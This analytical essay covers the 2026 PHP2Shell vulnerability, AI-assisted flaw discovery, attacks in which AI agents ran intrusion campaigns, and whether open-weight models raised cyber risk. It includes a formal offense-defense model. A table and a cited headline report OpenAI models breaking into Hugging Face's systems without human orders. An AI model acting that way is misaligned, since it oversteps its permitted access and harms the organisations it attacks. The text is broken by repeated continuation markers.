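In 2024, a developer under contract to The PHP Foundation noticed the first signs of one flaw while repairing a different problem that an outside audit had found, according to the foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew a practical way to attack it. Each possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking compatibility with older code, and the security team needed consensus to choose one. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the foundation now calls "a structural failure".

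AI helped researchers show that the weakness was dangerous. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif, which was auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz followed on August 24. According to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), the outside teams used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both closed-weight models. The first report came three days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so that model was not used in the original discovery.

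The foundation had scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact clear. A scan by one of the strongest models therefore does not prove that software is safe.

The fix came out 71 days after Calif's report, within the usual 90 days of secrecy, but secrecy failed shortly before the release. The developers had planned to release the fix on October 22, but on October 20 the flaws' identifying numbers began to circulate online, and PHP announced that fixes would come the next day. Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built open-source software, then published fixed versions about six hours early.

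Many website owners had no official fix that night. The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, and several other sites went offline. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, advised organisations that couldn't patch at once to consider disconnecting their web applications from the public internet (*Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP*, 2026).

A hint about the flaw was enough for a model to find it. Mowshowitz quotes Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, who learned on October 16 that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard gave a leading model little more than an instruction to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and it found the same flaw. Amazon reported attacks from October 17, four days before the fix. Those attackers may also have heard a rumour, or they may have found the flaw on their own, in which case they could have known about it for longer.

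By October 29 the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*), which is very few for a flaw in such common software. Dozens of experts had told Greig's outlet, The Record, that most attacks would need an exploit tailored to the target. Some sceptics quoted by Silcock think the danger was overblown from the start, because language models tend to produce "exploits" that work only under unrealistic assumptions. But the confirmed break-ins show that at least some of the exploits were real.

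Fixing PHP didn't fix every product that contains it. Palo Alto Networks, whose firewalls control traffic into company networks, confirmed on October 28 that attackers were using PHP2Shell against management pages its customers had left open to the internet. The next day, The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) listed 20 affected version lines, six of which still had no fix.

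Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that another PHP flaw became public two days after the PHP2Shell fixes. PHP was still preparing a fix for it on November 19, almost four weeks later.

### GitLab and the pressure on repair teams

GitLab, a service that companies use to store and manage their code, released a fix for a flaw on the same day as PHP. The flaw had the highest possible severity score and affected every version since 2014 that customers ran on their own servers. Someone using the handle joaxcar found it, their fourth such flaw in a month. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) mentions no use of AI. Four related finds in a month might reflect the use of an AI tool, or a skilled person who found one weak component and kept looking there. GitLab knew of no attacks, and on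 October 22 the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

GitLab's staff could update the company's own hosted service before the announcement, while PHP depends on a small group. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes volunteers and contractors who read every report and try to reproduce it before reaching a verdict. Between July and mid-October they published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. From August 11 they put fixing PHP2Shell ahead of everything else, eventually working through weekends and around the clock.

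The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency response teams at security companies were also under strain. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs. That interpretation is fair for an emergency lasting a few weeks. If October's pace becomes normal, the same teams will be slower to respond to the next flaw, and a break-in that takes longer to notice usually does more damage.

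Hurried repairs can also do harm. Nanos and colleagues cite a router upgrade that halted US flights and another upgrade during which the National Security Agency reportedly had an outage. They think that so far "the cure has been worse than the disease". They don't report that AI wrote the changes in either case, but they expect AI to make rushed changes more common because it can write them faster than people can review them.

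### More flaws, but how many more attacks?

The number of flaws found has clearly risen, and closed models have found many of the documented ones. More recently, in a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. They withheld the details and saw no immediate threat to the public.

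Successful attacks are harder to count because victims may not notice them or may keep quiet. A month of heavy losses can also have many causes. According to Nanos and colleagues, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost $6.34 billion in assets this autumn, far more than the known cost of any attack through PHP2Shell. But thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before language models could help, and no published evidence links this theft to an open-weight model.

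Investigators have found AI in several attacks:

| Case | What happened | Signs of AI | Downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's models broke into its systems | The models acted without a human attacker's orders | No |
| Targets across Asia, September and October | One operator got some access in 48 of 66 operations | AI agents ran the operations | The operator paid for accounts with AI services |
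| European government agency, October | Attackers reached password data within two hours | Commands laid out for a model to read | Unknown |
| Firewalls in four countries, October | Attackers took over 25 servers | DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude tools on the attackers' machines | Unknown |

The second case is the largest. *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, by the security company VULONE, describes an operator who accidentally left the whole project open to the internet. The operator's targets included Vietnam's defence ministry, Indonesia's intelligence agency, airlines and payment companies. In 45 of the 66 operations, the agents could run commands on a target's machine, including six in which they had full control. VULONE concluded that the operator spoke Chinese and wanted money, and found no evidence that a state was behind the attacks.

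Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) covers the firewall case. The attackers used a Chinese search engine to find about 19,000 firewalls, then narrowed the list to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They took over 25 servers (Greig counts 24 firewalls), mostly on October 23 and 24, just after PHP's fix came out. On most they only left a way to return later, but in a network linked to the US government they stole login details and went further.

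This is the clearest published sign linking open-weight models to a serious attack, because DeepSeek and Kimi are both open-weight families. But the attackers could have used either model through a hosted service, so it doesn't prove that open weights mattered. Dream, which sells its own AI security tools, also has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The firm infers AI help from the style and consistency of about 40 scripts.

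A separate campaign has been looking for servers that are still vulnerable to PHP2Shell. The security company CYFIRMA attributed it, with moderate confidence, to someone connected with North Korea's Lazarus hacking group. The campaign has a list of 216 target hosts, but being scanned does not mean a host was broken into.

So the public record fits Lambert's "acceleration" better than it fits a disaster. Attacks have still changed, since attackers are now running AI agents against dozens of organisations at a time. It is uncertain how much of this would have happened if Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek had not released their weights.

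### Working out what an open model added

To judge whether an open-weight model found on an attacker's computer caused the damage, an investigator has to ask what the attacker would have done without it. This means estimating marginal risk for an attack that has already happened.

In the firewall case, the attackers also had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so they could have used a closed model if it hadn't blocked them. They had copies of the firewall software in a laboratory and had worked out separate settings for many versions. People that skilled were breaking into firewalls before language models existed. DeepSeek and Kimi may have saved them days or weeks of work, and speed mattered because owners had just started to install the fix. But the attackers could probably have carried out at least part of the campaign without either model.

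The operator in Asia is a better candidate for an attack that needed AI, because one person would struggle to run 66 operations in three weeks by hand. It isn't obvious that the attack needed open weights. The agents used an estimated 36.7 billion tokens through a single access key, and the operator paid for them with six subscriptions and a set of accounts on a coding service. The providers could have noticed the traffic, and their billing records may still identify the operator.

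Open models could have made the operation much cheaper at list prices. At the rates from the UK institute's tests, 36.7 billion tokens would cost roughly $31,000 with Claude Opus, $17,000 with GLM-5.2 or $440 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro would fail more often, so the real saving would be smaller, but many more people could afford to try at that price.

Early reports can also get basic facts wrong. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, first reported that the attackers at the European agency got in through PHP2Shell. It later withdrew that claim because it couldn't confirm how they got in, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). The evidence of an AI agent came from commands that printed their results under neat headings, a format that is easy for a model to read. Many models could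 write commands like that, and so could a human programmer.

Private copies make the record even less complete, because the developer has no logs and the victim sees only the commands that reach its network. Suppose there are $N$ attacks with private copies, and investigators identify the model in a share $q$ of them, each independently of the rest. The chance that they identify none is

$$P(\text{none identified}) = (1-q)^N$$

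If $q$ is 10%, there is a 59% chance that none of five attacks would be identified, but only about a 0.5% chance that none of 50 would be. The real value of $q$ is unknown and could be much lower. If it is 1%, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 attacks would be identified. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore decent evidence against a huge number of attacks with GLM-5.3, but almost no evidence against a few dozen.

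Benefits to defenders should be judged the same way. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help contain an attack by OpenAI's models. During the PHP emergency, the Internet Archive used Claude to repair its older versions of PHP and ran models on its own machines to simulate attacks. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving both sides the same kind of tool. Both examples support this argument, but neither shows that the defenders would have failed without an open model, and the Internet Archive made its repairs with a closed one.

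### Why attackers may gain first

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders of software both invest more, the increase can favour attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search only a little for flaws, they tend to find different ones, so many of the flaws attackers find remain unfixed. When both search very thoroughly, defenders find almost all the flaws that attackers do.

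A simplified model shows how this works, and why it depends on repairs. Suppose a program has $n$ flaws. Attackers and defenders each find a share $p$ of them, independently, and a share $s$ of the defenders' finds are fixed on users' machines in time. The number of unfixed flaws that attackers know about is

$$U = n\,p\,(1 - s\,p)$$

For a program with 100 flaws:

| Share of flaws each side finds | All finds fixed in time | 80% fixed in time | 20% fixed in time |
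|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 74 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 80 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find in time, attackers do best when each side finds half the flaws, and have none left to exploit when both sides find them all. In general, attackers do best when each side finds a share $p = 1/(2s)$ of the flaws, where $s$ is the share of defenders' finds that are fixed in time. If $s$ is less than half, that point is above 100%, so better searching keeps helping attackers however good the models get.

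This suggests that the balance between attack and defence differs from one system to another. Mozilla repairs flaws so quickly that Firefox may be past the turning point or close to it. Open-source maintainers had patched 12% of Anthropic's reports by November. Even allowing for false alarms and later fixes, they are probably well short of the half they would need to reach the turning point. A device that never gets updates has an $s$ of zero, so it can never reach it.

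The assumption that the two sides search independently is probably wrong, because they use similar models. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP problem on the same day, and Chainguard found it in one night. Such overlap helps defenders who fix the flaws they find. If both sides found the same half of the 100 flaws and defenders fixed 80% of those in time, attackers would be left with 10 usable flaws instead of 30. But a flaw that both sides can find won't stay secret for long, so defenders have to fix it faster.

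PHP2Shell fits the early, dangerous phase of this pattern. A weakness that had been in PHP for about 14 years became a practical threat within weeks, and attackers used it before many server owners could respond. But the fix is permanent on every server that has installed it. Lambert expects the number of newly found vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before it levels off, which is compatible with Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. Neither source gives a date for the levelling off, and new code, much of it written by AI, will keep adding flaws.

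### What evidence would change the picture

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can wait for this evidence when the threat is criminals using open models to hack people. They would cause billions of dollars in damage, but people would see it and could respond. Waiting for visible harm from a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would be folly, because the AI would hide until it was ready. The argument for waiting is reasonable for a danger that grows gradually, but it is weaker for open weights than for most technologies, because a government that decides the damage is too high can't recall the model that caused it.

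Counting newly found flaws won't settle the question, since the count rises whether attackers or defenders find them. These measures would be more useful:

| Measure | Attack is gaining if | Defence is gaining if |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins through software flaws | They rise much faster than break-ins through stolen passwords | They stay level as stronger open models appear |
| Timing | More attacks begin before users can get a fix | Most users have the fix before the first attack |
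| Age of newly found flaws | Old flaws keep turning up at the same rate | Scans of old code find little, and most new flaws are in recent code |
| Who succeeds | People with no earlier skill break into well-protected organisations | Success still takes an expert team |
| Unrepaired reports | The backlog grows | The backlog shrinks although searching continues |

Comparing break-ins that use exploits with those that use stolen passwords helps because a general rise in crime would increase both, while better exploit-writing should mostly affect the first. To separate the effect of open weights from that of AI in general, investigators would also need to publish which models they find on attackers' machines and whether the attackers ran them privately. VULONE and Dream recovered unusually complete records because the attackers were careless, so their cases may not be typical.

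Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai also launched a service for defenders called OpenVuln, which scans code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). It would be useful to know how many flaws OpenVuln's users have repaired and how many they have found but left unrepaired.

Most of the dated predictions are still open. The conference forecasts end between April and October 2027, and jyn's one-year prediction ends in September. A research team could run a useful experiment much sooner by giving GLM-5.3 the old PHP code, without internet access or hints, and seeing whether it finds the PHP2Shell flaws. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 for about seven weeks before the first known PHP2Shell attacks, while most of the world's websites still had the flaws. If the model finds them, the small number of known attacks would mean that few people had tried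 or that other attacks had gone undetected. If it doesn't, closed models' lead protected those websites for longer than general test scores suggest.
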